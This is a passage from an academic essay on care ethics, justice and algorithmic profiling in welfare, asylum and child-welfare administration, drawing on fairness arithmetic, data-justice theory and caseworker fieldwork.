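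Improving one measure therefore worsens another. The agency would have to cut false flags in group A from 392 to 152 to raise precision there to 39 per cent while still catching 60 per cent of the group's wrong payments. A correctly paid claimant in group B would then be about 2.6 times as likely to face a review as one in group A. If the agency instead flagged 6.1 per cent of each group and kept precision at 20 per cent in both, the model would catch only 24 per cent of the wrong payments in group B, against 60 per cent in group A.

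Körtner and Bonoli (2021), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Delivery of Public Employment Services*, trace the best-known version of the dispute over fairness measures to COMPAS, a tool that courts in several US states use to predict reoffending. Critics found that its errors differed between African-American and white defendants. Defenders replied that its scores were equally valid for both groups. Both sides could be right, because many fairness measures are incompatible unless the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect. Even a perfect model would select groups at different rates if their base rates differed. With base rates of 2 per cent in group A and 5 per cent in group B, for example, it would flag those same percentages.

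An apparently small error rate can affect many people. In this calculation, the model flags 392 + 95 = 487 people whose payments were correct, about three for every wrong payment it finds. None of the three definitions limits that number. A model that flagged 10 per cent of correct payments in both groups would also satisfy equal error rates, but it would send 974 correctly paid people to review.

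Choosing between the definitions requires a view about what a flag does to people and what the agency owes them. If a flag leads to an intrusive review that delays payment, the false-positive rate matters a great deal to honest claimants. Being left out may be the greater harm when a flag brings extra help. Körtner and Bonoli describe profiling meant to find jobseekers at risk of long-term unemployment. Discrimination by employers raises that risk, so a model that picks it up may direct help to the people who face it. Körtner and Bonoli argue that agencies should state their policy objective before they choose a measure. They also separate the risk of staying unemployed from the benefit of a particular course, because the person at greatest risk is not always the one the course would help most.

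Statistical fairness lets auditors find differences between groups that no individual could see, and offers remedies such as retraining a model or dropping a variable. But auditors need to know who belongs to which group, and data protection law restricts the use of ethnicity, health and other sensitive data. The European Union's 2026 regulation now lets agencies that use AI, as well as AI developers, process such data to detect and correct bias. They may do this only where it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not work, and they must delete the data afterwards. This permission does not oblige agencies to look for bias.

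The numbers also depend on how an agency defines and finds errors. "Wrongly paid" may cover a claimant's lie, an official's mistake and an employer's faulty payroll report. Group B's rate could be higher only because its members have irregular wages, which are harder to record. An agency that has checked group B more often will also have found more errors there.

Even an accurate model with perfect measurements can widen gaps when resources are scarce. Moon and Guha (2026) showed this mathematically in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* for systems that rank people and serve the highest category first. They assumed that everyone within a category has an equal chance of being served, so no discrimination occurs inside it.

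In a hypothetical case, two groups contain 100 people each. A ranking places 40 people from the first group and 10 from the second in the top category, and everyone else in the lower one. With 150 places, the office serves all 50 people in the top category and two-thirds of the rest, so 80 per cent of the first group and 70 per cent of the second get a place. With only 50 places, the shares fall to 40 per cent and 10 per cent. The first group's rate rises from about 1.1 times the second's to four times, even though the ranking has not changed.

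Moon and Guha found that with other rankings, the ratio between groups can grow without limit as resources run out. They compared this with a system that reserves a fixed share of places for each category, where the ratio stays the same as the budget shrinks, as long as no category has more places than people. That system avoids shutting out the lower categories, but it gives some places to people with less urgent needs. A model's error rates would not show which system is better or why there are only 50 places.

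### Data justice

Data justice scholars take up wider questions, including who decides how much help is available and who designs the system that rations it. Linnet Taylor of Tilburg University set out an influential account in *What Is Data Justice?* (2017), defining data justice as fairness in how people are made visible, represented and treated as a result of the data they produce. Her account has three parts, each with two components.

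Visibility covers both the chance to be represented in data and the protection of privacy. People need both, and a benefits office can fail to provide either. The Universal Credit form that left out homeless accommodation recorded too little about claimants, and reviews that require unedited bank statements expose too much. Engagement with technology covers a share in the benefits of data and the freedom to decline a technology, which benefit claimants seldom have. Non-discrimination covers the power to identify and challenge bias and the government's duty to prevent it.

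Taylor drew on the capability approach of the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who judge social arrangements by what people can actually do and be. On this view, equal treatment by a data system may not be enough. The same online form gives different opportunities to someone with a laptop and someone who shares a phone, so an evaluator has to know how people live.

For *Towards Data Justice?* (2016), Lina Dencik, Arne Hintz and Jonathan Cable interviewed British activists after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by intelligence agencies. Campaigners on other social issues tended to leave surveillance to digital rights specialists, whose main answers were encryption and better privacy law. The researchers proposed data justice as a way to connect data collection with the inequalities those campaigners already opposed. Dencik and Hintz developed the idea further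 with Joanna Redden and Emiliano Treré, treating data systems as part of wider economic and political arrangements. In her work on the welfare state, Dencik objects that risk scores present social problems as properties of individuals and families.

Austria's employment service developed a model to sort jobseekers into those with high, middling and low chances of finding work, and planned to concentrate its more expensive support on the middle group. Doris Allhutter and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, examined the model as an instrument of austerity. It lowered women's scores, and lowered them further if they had care duties, but did not count the same duties against men. From the standpoint of data justice, even an accurate model of the labour market would not justify the policy, because the service would have used employers' treatment of mothers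 as a reason to spend less on them. The service could instead have used the same predictions to give its best support to people with low scores.

Poland's job centres were also rationing help. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur report that in 2011 fewer than 13 in every 100 registered unemployed people received training or another form of active help. The groups given priority by law made up about 90 per cent of the unemployed, so the priority rules excluded few people. Politicians promoted profiling as a way to improve efficiency and tailor help, without mentioning low spending and staff shortages. Jędrzej Niklas wrote in *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), published by the Berlin research institute HIIG, that a person's profile could block access to help and was hard to change. Better safeguards could have helped people placed in the wrong group, but they could not have increased the number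 of places available.

The remedies are therefore mostly political. An agency could give claimants a say before it buys a system and the power to reject it, and a government could pay for more support instead of more precise rationing. Some care ethicists criticize justice frameworks in general for ignoring power or context, but this criticism applies less to data justice than to measuring fairness by error rates.

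The breadth of Taylor's account of data justice makes it harder to apply. It gives no formula for deciding when the benefit of being visible outweighs the loss of privacy, and a tribunal cannot easily order a ministry to change the balance of power. The account also gives limited guidance to a caseworker who already has the software, a full list of appointments and a worried claimant to help.

### Five standards in a Danish dispute

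People who argue over a real system rarely keep to one framework. Denmark's employment agency developed a tool that predicts which newly unemployed people are at risk of long-term unemployment. *The politics of algorithmic profiling of unemployed* (2025) follows the dispute over the tool through documents from 2014 to 2022. It identifies five moral standards that people used to justify and criticise the tool: accuracy, efficiency, equity, privacy and discretion. Most earlier research had focused instead on whether such profiling was legitimate.

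Only some of the values used to judge public-sector data work correspond to the justice frameworks. Privacy is a legal right. Equity overlaps with non-discrimination law, statistical fairness and data justice, which is one reason people who agree that a tool should be equitable can still disagree about what to change. Accuracy and efficiency are standards of good administration, and an agency can meet both while treating people unjustly. Discretion is closer to care ethics.

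An official who presents a tool as accurate, cheap and purely advisory appeals to three standards that may conflict. Using more personal data may improve accuracy but reduce privacy. Letting caseworkers disregard the score protects their discretion but may reduce the time the tool saves. The think tank DataEthics attacked the legal basis for the Danish tool on privacy grounds. It objected to the minister's sweeping powers to have unemployed people profiled from several public registers, and evidence that the predictions were accurate would not have answered that objection.

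People who defend discretion often claim that caseworkers have information that a model lacks, and research in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, supports them. *Risk scores for long-term unemployment and the assignment to job search counseling*, by Ernst, Spinnewijn and Mueller, compared jobseekers whom a risk-scoring algorithm selected for counselling with those whom counsellors selected and those who chose it themselves. Counsellors appeared to have valuable information about people's chances of finding work that the risk score did not capture. That is a reason to let them depart from the score, but it does not show that they would do so even-handedly across groups.

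## Where the arguments for care and justice conflict

Philosophers have argued since the 1980s about whether caring well for one person conflicts with being just to everyone else. Welfare offices complicate this debate because many of their dilemmas have little to do with moral theory. For example, an official with six minutes per case cannot listen properly to one claimant without being unfair to others in the queue, but this is because the office is understaffed. A useful test of whether care and justice themselves conflict is whether the dilemma would remain in an office with enough money and sensible rules.

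### A missed deadline in hospital

Suppose a claimant, Anna, must confirm online by 10 May that nothing in her household has changed. She is in hospital with a burst appendix from 6 to 20 May. On 11 May a computer model flags her missing confirmation as a sign that she may be hiding a change, and the office suspends her payment. Nothing has changed, so the flag is a false positive, although she did miss the deadline. She comes home to an empty bank account, with rent due on 1 June.

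Anna is invented, but her situation is realistic. The British Academy lists suspended payments among the penalties for Universal Credit claimants who do not meet their obligations. Saikkonen and Choroszewicz (2025), in *Fostering Socially and Ecologically Sustainable Digitalisation of Welfare States*, warn that AI and digital technologies often overlook vulnerable citizens.

| | Rights require | Equal treatment requires | Care requires |
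|---|---|---|---|
| Before the office stops the money | A legal power to suspend, and notice with a chance to reply | The same period of grace for everyone who misses the deadline | Somebody to wonder why Anna has gone quiet and try to reach her |
| When Anna rings on 21 May | Reasons that mention the model, and an official with authority to reverse the decision | The exception that any other hospital patient would get on the same proof | Questions about what she needs first, and how she can manage paperwork while she is ill |
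| Afterwards | Full arrears and a corrected record | A search for other patients whom the model flagged | A call to find out whether the money came and how she is coping |

All three standards support restoring the payment, but they differ on when the office has done enough. Anna's legal claim ends once she has received her arrears, been given reasons and had her record cleared. Equal treatment also requires the office to look for patients who were too ill or discouraged to ring. An official who does all this may still fall short on care by not noticing that Anna cannot carry shopping up to her flat.

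Equal treatment alone does not protect a claimant who misses a deadline because of illness, since an office that suspends everyone who misses a deadline treats them all the same. Somebody has to decide which differences between claimants matter, and officials often discover those differences by paying attention to one person.

### When the caseworker has favourites

Suppose the caseworker who takes Anna's call likes her. She apologises and explains herself clearly, so he restores her payment within the hour and rings again on Friday to see how she is. Paul left the same ward on the same day and had missed the same deadline. He swears at the caseworker, explains himself badly and waits five weeks for his payment. The caseworker has followed the guidance, which lets him decide how fast to act and which excuses to believe.

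Anna received only what the office owed her, so treating her worse would not put things right. Paul can appeal and may win his arrears, but he cannot learn from his own file that someone in his position waited an hour. Somebody has to compare the caseworker's decisions across similar claims to discover the unfairness. If the people the caseworker likes mostly share his ethnic background, the comparison may also reveal unlawful discrimination.

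In *The Ethics of Care*, Held (2006) gives a reason to doubt that the caseworker is practising care ethics even towards Anna. She argues that a parent who persistently favours one of two children, without a reason such as greater need, is not caring well for them. The caseworker similarly responds to charm instead of need, and Paul may be rude because he is in pain or afraid. Marilyn Friedman, in an essay that Larrabee reprinted, gives a political example of care without justice in Richard J. Daley, the mayor of Chicago, who was legendary for looking after his relatives, friends and political allies.

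Care ethicists can therefore condemn favouritism, but they may not notice it if they study only the relationship in front of them. Anna would truthfully call the caseworker attentive, competent and responsive, and he would sincerely believe he cared. Neither has any reason to think about Paul. The more freedom an office gives its caseworkers to respond to individuals, the more it needs to compare how they treat different people.

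### Five conflicts tested

Most of the conflict between attending to the particular case and treating people equally comes from rules that lack exceptions for relevant differences. The principle of treating like cases alike only rules out distinctions that have no relevant basis, and being in hospital on the day of a deadline is plainly relevant. An office can write an exception for hospital patients and a broader one for any good reason, which would also cover a man who spent the week at his dying father's bedside.

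The arguments for care and justice still conflict over reasons that an official cannot state in general terms. Held reports that most care ethicists think a particular person's claim can be valid even if the judgement behind it does not apply to everyone in a similar position. That is plausible for a parent, but an official spending public money should be able to tell one client why another's case was different, and knowing the other client personally is not an adequate reason. The political philosopher Brian Barry, whom Held criticises, argues that impartiality applies to a society's rules, and that rules everyone could accept may let people favour their own families and friends. On similar grounds, an office could give longer appointments to anyone just out of hospital, but it could not let caseworkers give them to whomever they choose.

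**Knowing a person well versus privacy.** Data minimisation is the legal principle that an organisation should collect only the data it needs for a stated purpose. A letter showing when Anna entered and left hospital is enough to lift the suspension. To help her plan the next month, the caseworker would also need to know how ill she is and who is at home. But if she mentions that her boyfriend has been staying to look after her, an official might investigate whether she has an undeclared partner.

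A daily feed of hospital admissions could have prevented the mistake, but the benefits office would then have learned about every claimant's hospital stays, including those on psychiatric wards. Checking admissions only when someone misses a deadline would expose far fewer people, though it would still reveal something Anna might prefer to keep private.

Kersing's (2026) doctoral thesis includes the views of Ceylan, a Dutch claimant who calls case managers "control freaks" and wants claimants to see everything the municipality holds about them, including officials' notes. Care and justice both support this, because people who can read their files can challenge decisions and correct a caseworker's picture of their lives. But open files do not reduce how much officials know, and care and justice conflict over that knowledge because the facts that help officials support a claimant can also help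 them intrude. An office can lower this risk by separating support staff from investigators and letting claimants decline questions that do not affect their entitlement.

**Need and entitlement.** Suppose the caseworker finds that a payroll error in March led to Anna being overpaid £400. She had no right to the money, but she is ill and short of cash. If the rules require her to repay it at once, he must choose between enforcing them and protecting her. If they spread repayment over two years, he can ask for less than £17 a month and offer everyone the same terms. More generous benefits would also make the choice less painful.

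Even in a rich country, what people need can differ from what they are entitled to. If Anna's sister paid the rent while Anna's payments were stopped, Anna may no longer need her arrears urgently, but they are still hers, and a caseworker who gave them to someone poorer would wrong her.

Held uses welfare to show that people may need different kinds of help. For competent adults whose only major problem is a lack of money, she would rather provide payments as a right than social workers, who often threaten their autonomy. Other people have lasting needs because of illness, disability or poor care in childhood. They need particular people who can respond flexibly, which equal payments to everyone in a category will not provide. Her division is sensible, but somebody has to find out which kind of help each claimant needs, and that again raises the problems of privacy and discretion.

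**Discretion and predictability.** Software that narrows caseworkers' discretion can also make decisions more consistent, as the social policy network ESPAnet observes in an outline for a conference session. Automatic suspension after a missed deadline is predictable, but it hurt Anna. If caseworkers could decide freely instead, she would depend on getting a sympathetic one. An office can avoid much of this dilemma by giving hospital patients a fixed grace period and publishing the reasons it accepts for missing a deadline in less common cases.

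Care ethicists also value predictability, because "caring with", the last of Tronto's phases of care, depends on people being able to count on help. But officials cannot foresee every circumstance, and the more freedom they have to judge new ones, the harder it is for claimants to predict the decision. This part of the conflict would remain even in an ideal office. The stakes are lower if a caseworker can lift a suspension alone but needs a colleague's agreement to impose one, although Paul would still have had to wait.

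**Protection and autonomy.** Anna sounds confused on the phone. She says she has hardly eaten but does not want visitors. The caseworker could send a social worker anyway, or pay her rent directly to the landlord so that she cannot fall behind. Doing either against her wishes would be paternalistic. Mol's example of the man who would not get out of bed suggests asking what is wrong before choosing. Perhaps Anna is ashamed of the state of her flat and would welcome a visit next week.

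However, some people understand an offer of help and still refuse it, and a bigger budget would not remove the choice between respecting their refusal and preventing harm. This conflict arises within both traditions rather than between care and justice, so people who share a tradition can still disagree about what to do. Human rights law protects both life and private life, and a care ethicist wants both to keep Anna safe and to take her refusal seriously.

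### Control, staffing and time for care

Governments often promise that digital tools will ease these conflicts by taking over tedious tasks and freeing staff time and other resources for care. *Tensions in digital welfare states* (Zakharova, Jarke and Kaun, 2024) examines this promise and argues that developers often build such tools according to a logic of control, aimed at surveillance and efficiency, which makes careful engagement with people harder. It proposes looking for tensions between care and control in values, infrastructures and work. *Datafied Education* (Zakharova, 2023) applied the same three headings to schools, asking who benefits from the values of care, how data systems fit into daily practice, and who is responsible for the data work.

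These questions help explain what went wrong for Anna. The office may value early checks because they save public money, and they can also help some claimants by stopping a debt from growing. But its infrastructure treats a missing reply as suspicious and gives a hospital patient no simple way to explain it. Anna then has to do much of the work of correcting the error while she recovers from an operation. Zakharova and colleagues' article is conceptual and uses three short cases as illustrations, so it can identify such tensions but not show how common they are.

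Whether automation produces more care also depends on what managers do with the time it saves. If a caseworker handles 150 flags a month at 20 minutes each, the work takes 50 hours, and software that halves the time per flag frees 25. The office could use those hours to phone people like Anna, which would give claimants more care, but it could also give the caseworker another 150 flags or cut staff, which would not.

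Scarcity also makes fairness harder. If 30 people need a call today and the caseworker has time for five, choosing the people he likes is unfair and drawing lots ignores need. He could rank people by need, but he may not know enough to do so without calling them. He faces a real dilemma, but it does not show that care and justice are incompatible in principle. The people who set his workload bear much of the responsibility for the dilemma.

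### How philosophers relate care and justice

Gilligan regards care and justice as two perspectives on the same problem. In *Moral orientation and moral development*, she compares them to an ambiguous drawing that viewers can see as either a vase or two faces. People see one image first, and even after seeing both they often find one more compelling. Santa Clara University's *Men Women Justice Compassion* quotes the two moral demands she has in mind: not to treat others unfairly and not to turn away from someone in need. A caseworker who sees only a missed deadline in Anna's file could look again and see a person who may be in trouble.

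Held objects that people who must act sometimes have to choose between the two interpretations. When divorcing parents live far apart, for example, a court has to decide where their child will live. It could give most weight to a parent's rights or income, or to which parent has looked after the child and has the child's trust. A judge can see the case both ways and still not know which consideration should take priority.

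Held proposes that caring relations form a wider network within which people should demand justice. She had earlier considered treating justice as a set of minimum duties and care as everything above them. She gave up this idea because care has minimums too, such as the emotional care a child needs to develop, and because people can perhaps always achieve more justice. She also rejected the idea that justice sets the limits within which people pursue caring relationships. If anything sets such limits, she argues, it is children's need for care, which constrains even the pursuit of justice.

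Held's main argument for putting care first is that families have long had care with little justice, whereas no child would survive to have rights without care. This shows that human life depends on care, but it also depends on food, and few people would base an ethical framework on nutrition. Held adds that care is the more inclusive value, which is harder to establish. She also thinks that respect for rights requires people to care whether strangers' rights are respected.

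In practice, Held gives justice priority in law and care priority among family and friends, without excluding either value from either setting. A benefits office is hard to place in this division because it applies the law to people in need. Engster, in *Care and Justice*, criticises existing positions in the debate for relying on vague ideas of justice. He holds that care ethics can support a comprehensive theory of justice, but suggests that it may not be the best guide when parties are in stark conflict. If Anna and the department disagree about whether stopping her payments was lawful, she needs an independent tribunal more than a better relationship with the department.

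Tronto makes fairness part of the question of who does the caring. In *Moral Boundaries*, she wants an account of moral life that helps people "respect and deal justly with others", and she argues that this requires honouring the caring work that fills most people's lives. In Anna's case, she would also consider the sister who took unpaid leave to sort out the claim and the caseworker who made calls in his lunch hour. Her approach is more useful for identifying who should be responsible for preventing such cases than for deciding whether a particular suspension was lawful.

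Susan Moller Okin and Friedman each argue that the contrast between care and justice is overdrawn. Okin's 1989 argument concerns the philosopher John Rawls, who imagined people choosing principles for their society from an "original position", behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides who each of them will be. These people try to do well for themselves, which seems far removed from care. Okin replied that because they could turn out to be anyone, they must consider each position in turn, and that philosophers who use the method need empathy and must listen to people whose lives differ from theirs. People who did not know whether they would be Anna, Paul, the caseworker or a taxpayer would probably want an exception for hospital patients.

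Jaggar (2015), in *On Susan Moller Okin's “Reason and Feeling in Thinking about Justice”*, agrees that Okin corrected some misunderstandings of Rawls but denies that she closed the gap between his theory and care ethics. Gilligan and other early care theorists used "care" to mean a response to needs that someone perceives directly in a particular person, which is different from a general concern for everybody. Jaggar also notes that the original position gives no principled way to decide which disadvantaged groups to consider, so its users can easily overlook some. Okin's argument is therefore more useful to the people who write the deadline rule than to the caseworker who notices that Anna sounds confused.

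Friedman takes justice to mean giving people their due, which applies to friends and relatives as well as strangers. One partner may do most of the work of a relationship, and people who trust each other can harm each other in ways that call for redress. Friedman also argues that Gilligan described justice too narrowly, as a right to be left alone, and so ignored positive rights such as the right to welfare. Friedman thinks care in public life can take the form of welfare programmes and famine relief.

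Friedman still sees an important difference between commitment to particular people and commitment to general rules. Most people have both commitments, but she doubts that anyone can focus on both at once in a single case. She suggests responding closely to the people one knows well and settling for equal respect, under rules, for the many one cannot know.

Her account fits a welfare office well, because an organisation can give different people the tasks that one person cannot do at once. A caseworker can concentrate on Anna during the call, and a supervisor can later compare her treatment with Paul's. The comparison will help only if the supervisor can change what happens to Paul.

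### Objections to care ethics

Critics often accuse care ethicists of paternalism. Held had suggested imagining social relations as like those between a mothering person and a child, instead of as contracts between self-interested strangers. Ann Cudd objected that she is not a child, and that most adults don't want care from most other people. Held replied that the model was an exercise of the imagination, and argued that it might be useful for deciding how to treat people who are seriously ill or heavily medicated, as Anna was in hospital.

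That reply is weaker once Anna is at home and able to make decisions. Held proposes a better safeguard in Marshall's interview with her, *the ethics of care*. She would judge care as much from the recipient's point of view as from the provider's, and reform care that is domineering or demeaning. But a claimant may hesitate to criticise an official who can affect her income. A right to refuse help and complain to someone else would protect her better than an invitation to give the caseworker feedback.

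Favouritism also raises the question of whether care can reach strangers at all. Mendus (1993), in *Different Voices, Still Lives*, argues that an ethics of care is difficult to extend beyond the people one knows. Held accepts that caring for distant people takes work, including trying to understand their situation from their point of view. Welfare officials have an advantage because the state pays them to help strangers, but they still have to avoid giving most of their effort to strangers who resemble their friends.

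Care ethics may also encourage the exploitation of carers. Held discusses Diemut Bubeck's argument that women do most unpaid care and are less able to take paid work as a result. Praising their devotion without asking who else should share the work can help keep them in that position. Wilson similarly argues that attention to others is not enough in a society that oppresses women, and that women must receive care as well as give it.

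Bubeck's solution is to include justice in the practice of care, because carers have limited time and must decide how to divide it among the people who need them. Held shares her concern but keeps the two values separate, since sharing care equally makes it fairer but not necessarily better. The distinction matters in an office where staff cover vacancies by working through their breaks, because claimants may receive excellent care while managers may see no reason to hire anyone.

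Uma Narayan objects that care can be used to justify power. In *Colonialism and Its Others*, Narayan (1995) observes that European states seldom defended slavery and empire on grounds of self-interest alone. They described colonised people as childlike and in need of guidance, and claimed that forced conversion served these people's spiritual welfare and that drawing them into the colonial economy brought them material progress. Narayan argues that such claims served mainly to make domination acceptable to the people who carried it out.

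Appeals to universal rights did not prevent colonialism. Narayan notes that most liberal political theorists of the period readily endorsed it, and that colonisers denied colonised people the rights they claimed for themselves. Colonisers and colonised both knew that they depended on each other, but gave very different accounts of the relationship. Recognising that people depend on each other therefore does not settle who gets to define their needs. Benefit claimants are not a colonised people, but a similar dispute can arise if an official describes a compulsory appointment as support and the claimant experiences it as surveillance.

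Without rejecting care, Narayan challenges Held's claim that families can have care without justice. She points to India, where some families give daughters less food and medical attention than sons. Those girls will not receive adequate care until their families and society treat them more justly. In other cases, attention to suffering can lead to justice. Narratives by enslaved people, for example, made it harder for the powerful to believe that slaves were content. Narayan therefore suggests that care and justice often provide "enabling conditions" for each other, though she does not offer this as a complete theory of their relationship.

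Held cites the legal scholar Patricia Williams, who argues that the language of rights has been politically effective for Black Americans, while describing their needs has not. In a welfare office, too, an account of hardship may win an official's sympathy without giving the claimant any power to insist on a different decision.

Later writers have disagreed about how far Narayan's criticism goes. *Toward a Postcolonial Ethics of Care* treats the charge of paternalism as a warning for care ethicists about the control that can develop within relationships. *Medical Colonialism and the Power to Care* goes further in its analysis of government-run services for Indigenous people. It argues that care and violence can coincide, so reformers cannot defend care simply by saying that harmful services were never really care. It also warns that inviting Indigenous people to participate in such services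 may amount to demanding that they assimilate. A benefits office could face similar criticism if it consulted claimants about the wording of its reminders but gave them no say in whether a missed reply should stop their payments.

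## Studies of caseworkers and claimants

Anna, Paul and their caseworker are invented. To study real offices, researchers have sat in on interviews, followed staff through their shifts and asked them to explain their decisions. Volckmar-Eeg and Andresen (2025) point out in *Detective Work and Invisible Assessments* that researchers know little about how caseworkers turn the information they receive into decisions. Most fieldwork on those decisions relies on staff, who know less about whether claimants felt cared for than about the care they themselves tried to give.

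### How care can complete an asylum file

In Danish asylum casework, a missing fact can lead the state to send someone back to the danger they fled. Three researchers studied this work between June 2021 and May 2022. One of them spent about 160 hours observing staff at two charities, the Danish Red Cross and the Danish Refugee Council, and sat in on 30 of their meetings with asylum seekers. She also did 19 interviews: ten with legal counsellors at the Refugee Council, five with Red Cross care workers and four with case officers at the Danish Immigration Service, which decides applications. The team first planned to study how data moved between these organisations, and turned to care only after it came up in early interviews.

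Danish law grants asylum on three grounds: persecution aimed at the applicant personally; a risk of torture, execution or similar treatment; and general violence such as war, which brings only temporary protection. Applicants who can write fill in a form and then attend interviews that may last seven or eight hours. Officers compare each account with the earlier ones, and sometimes with data from phones and social media. Contradictions count against an applicant's credibility, so applicants need to give the relevant facts early and consistently, but many do not know which facts those are. The researchers borrowed Mol's idea of care as continuing adjustment and found that care affected the file in three ways, which they called ambivalence, translation and attentiveness to new information.

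Ambivalence is the strain that caseworkers feel when they want to help someone the law does not cover, or when they have to help and police the same person. An immigration officer described a man from an Indian slum who sat crying all day. The officer felt sorry for him but agreed with the rejection, because poverty is not a ground for asylum. Red Cross workers supported residents at a "return centre", a former barracks that housed about 110 people, most of them rejected applicants. They also had to report residents who broke the house rules. Immigration officials read these reports and might ask why there was no police report, and a bad record could affect a resident's case or get them moved to another centre.

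A resident who confides in such a worker is also talking to someone who keeps a file on them. The researchers conclude that ambivalence influences which facts enter the file. Their evidence is better on what workers had to record than on what they left out, since workers had good reason not to tell an observer about breaches they had ignored.

Translation mostly meant explaining what the authorities would count as relevant and credible, though it sometimes meant using an interpreter. At the first interview, officers ask applicants to describe their reasons for fleeing "briefly", so some leave out whole events. If they mention those events at the second interview, the officer may treat the longer account as a contradiction. Refugee Council counsellors advised people to write to the immigration service between the interviews, saying that they had now received advice and understood that they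 should have included more. The service would then have the new facts and a reason for the delay before the second interview. One counsellor estimated that almost 90 per cent of the women who came to the council did not know that female genital mutilation could matter to their claim.

Immigration officers varied in how much they explained to applicants. One made a point of personally explaining the applicant's rights and duties, while some colleagues left the interpreter to read out the guidance. This officer insisted that a caring manner did not change the decision, but also said that officers were more likely to believe people who told their story well. If a caring manner helps people talk about rape or sexuality, as the officer thought, it could make them more likely to be believed and so change the decision. Nobody compared the outcomes of gentle and brisk interviews, so the fieldwork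 does not show whether this happened.

Attentiveness to new information matters most after a final rejection, because the Refugee Appeals Board reopens a case only for "new substantial information". One woman had fled with her children from a husband who tortured them. She did not know that this could support her claim, so she gave the authorities a different reason, and they rejected the family. At one asylum centre she told a Red Cross health clinic what had happened, but the clinic did not act on it. The family then spent about a year and a half at a return centre. A Red Cross care worker she confided in there suggested that she talk to the Refugee Council. With her consent, the council asked for the clinic's records and took the new information to the immigration service, which granted the family protection after they had been in the system for more than four years.

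The researchers connect such cases with the administrative law principle that an authority must document a case sufficiently before deciding it. In asylum work, the decisive facts may exist only in the applicant's memory. She will disclose them only if she knows that they matter and trusts the person listening, and they will reach the authority only if that person recognises their importance and acts on it. If nobody does this work, an officer can follow every step of the procedure and still decide on an incomplete file. On this argument, care helps the authority meet its legal duty and the applicant secure her rights.

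The woman's story is good evidence that care can do this. The facts were the same at both decisions, but by the second somebody had listened to her and known where to send her. The story is weaker evidence for the researchers' broader view that care is essential to a well-documented case, because some applicants may give a full account without it. It also shows that informal care can be unreliable, since the clinic heard the same facts and did nothing. Legal advice for every applicant before they fill in the form would depend less on luck, though someone who is ashamed of what happened to her might still need months to trust an adviser.

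The researchers treat relevance, consistency and coherence as marks of good data, but coherence doesn't show whether a story is true. Counsellors might therefore help people to make weak claims sound convincing, though the advice the researchers recorded was more scrupulous than that. One counsellor wanted applicants to say only what they remembered and to make sure that the officer wrote down any doubts.

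### When duties and routine work fall away

The asylum workers had to care for people within rules they could not change. The Danish government suspended many of the rules for job centres between 12 March and 15 May 2020, during the first Covid-19 lockdown. Unemployed people no longer had to attend meetings or training, and they did not risk a sanction for staying away. For *From Efficiency to Care*, Flügge and Møller followed six job consultants in three municipalities for ten weeks from late April, carrying out more than 60 interviews in all. They present their findings through "Peter", a composite of the six.

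Peter, a caseworker, normally spent almost half the time in his 25 weekly interviews explaining rights and duties. During the lockdown, he rang newly unemployed people to ask how they were coping and to identify anyone especially vulnerable or lonely. The calls were voluntary, and he called them "care interviews". He still had to classify each person as ready for education or not, because their benefits depended on it. Efficiency now meant reaching as many people as possible so that they could be paid.

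The casework software was designed for first interviews held in person, so Peter initially recorded these calls as memos. In late April, the national agency told consultants to convert the memos into "interviews", which managers could count and for which the state reimbursed the job centres. Peter considered this meaningless. He also worried about the claimants, because a friendly call in which nobody had mentioned legal duties would now look like a formal interview. After the duties returned, a red box on the screen displayed a warning that a first interview by phone did not count, although it did under emergency legislation. He logged it as a phone call anyway and hoped somebody would fix the error. A colleague logged hers as in-person interviews and added a note that they had taken place remotely.

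Flügge and Møller describe a shift from efficiency towards care as the data infrastructure broke down, but the suspension of duties and sanctions probably explains more of it than the breakdown does. When the duties returned, the conversations turned back to rights and obligations, even though Peter was still working by phone with software that did not fit the work.

The consultants reported that people were happy to get the calls, but the researchers did not interview any claimants. Consultants missed signs over the phone that they relied on in person, such as the smell of alcohol, shaking hands or missing teeth, and claimants could hide their problems more easily. But some consultants thought that claimants felt safer and more like equals on the phone.

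Automation is another way to relieve caseworkers of routine tasks. Lupita Svensson's *The Role of Discretion from the Perspective of Social Work Professionalism* draws on interviews with caseworkers and team leaders in five Swedish municipalities that had introduced automated decision-making in social assistance. The interviews indicated that automation can leave more time for meeting clients and that caseworkers felt more secure in using their discretion. These findings are more favourable than Svensson's earlier argument that individual assessment became impossible once programmers had turned the law into code. Both could be true if the software takes over standard decisions and leaves staff more confident about the rest. But caseworkers can feel secure in their discretion without giving claimants more individual decisions.

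### Working around the software

Where the rules and the software stay in place, caseworkers often adapt them case by case. For *Doing Ethics Work in Digitalised Welfare* (2026), Julia Carlsson, Teres Hjärpe and Petra Svensson interviewed 45 social workers in Sweden and spent about 200 hours shadowing staff in child and family services and in economic assistance. "Ethics work" is their term for noticing that something morally important is at stake, interpreting it and responding. When a digital system caused friction or put a client at risk, social workers adjusted, supplemented or bypassed its routines. The researchers found that staff still used ethical judgement, but that digital systems had changed when and how they used it, since ethical concerns now often arose from the logic of the system itself.

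*Summarizing "Making digital welfare work"* (Hjärpe, Carlsson and Svensson, 2026), by the same team, calls filling such gaps "digital compensatory work" and argues that it helps sustain the wider digital infrastructure. Because staff quietly correct a system's mistakes, managers may think it works well.

At a child welfare agency in Wisconsin, the corrections distorted the data. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) reports on two years of fieldwork there, including 80 team meetings and 20 staff interviews. Caseworkers fill in an assessment called Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS), whose 104 items were meant to give everyone involved with a foster child a shared way to discuss the child's needs. An algorithm now also uses the scores to recommend mental health services, choose one of five levels of foster care and calculate the foster parents' pay.

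Staff changed the scores for several reasons. One staff member described a child who became so depressed every holiday season that a foster parent had to give up work to look after them. CANS covers only the previous 30 days, so staff edited the scores before the holidays. Caseworkers also exaggerated children's needs to help foster parents who were paid too little, because losing the home would mean another move for the child. When no place was available at the recommended level of care, they changed the scores to match one that was. But some foster parents pressed for higher scores only because a previous child had brought in more money.

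As a result, some children went to therapy they did not need, and the agency could no longer trust its own data. The payment rule was also perverse, because foster parents received less money when they helped a child improve. Sixteen of the 20 interviewees said the algorithm had harmed social work practice. A programme director denied that staff were gaming the algorithm, arguing that all policy is contradictory and caseworkers have to bend it to make it work for people.

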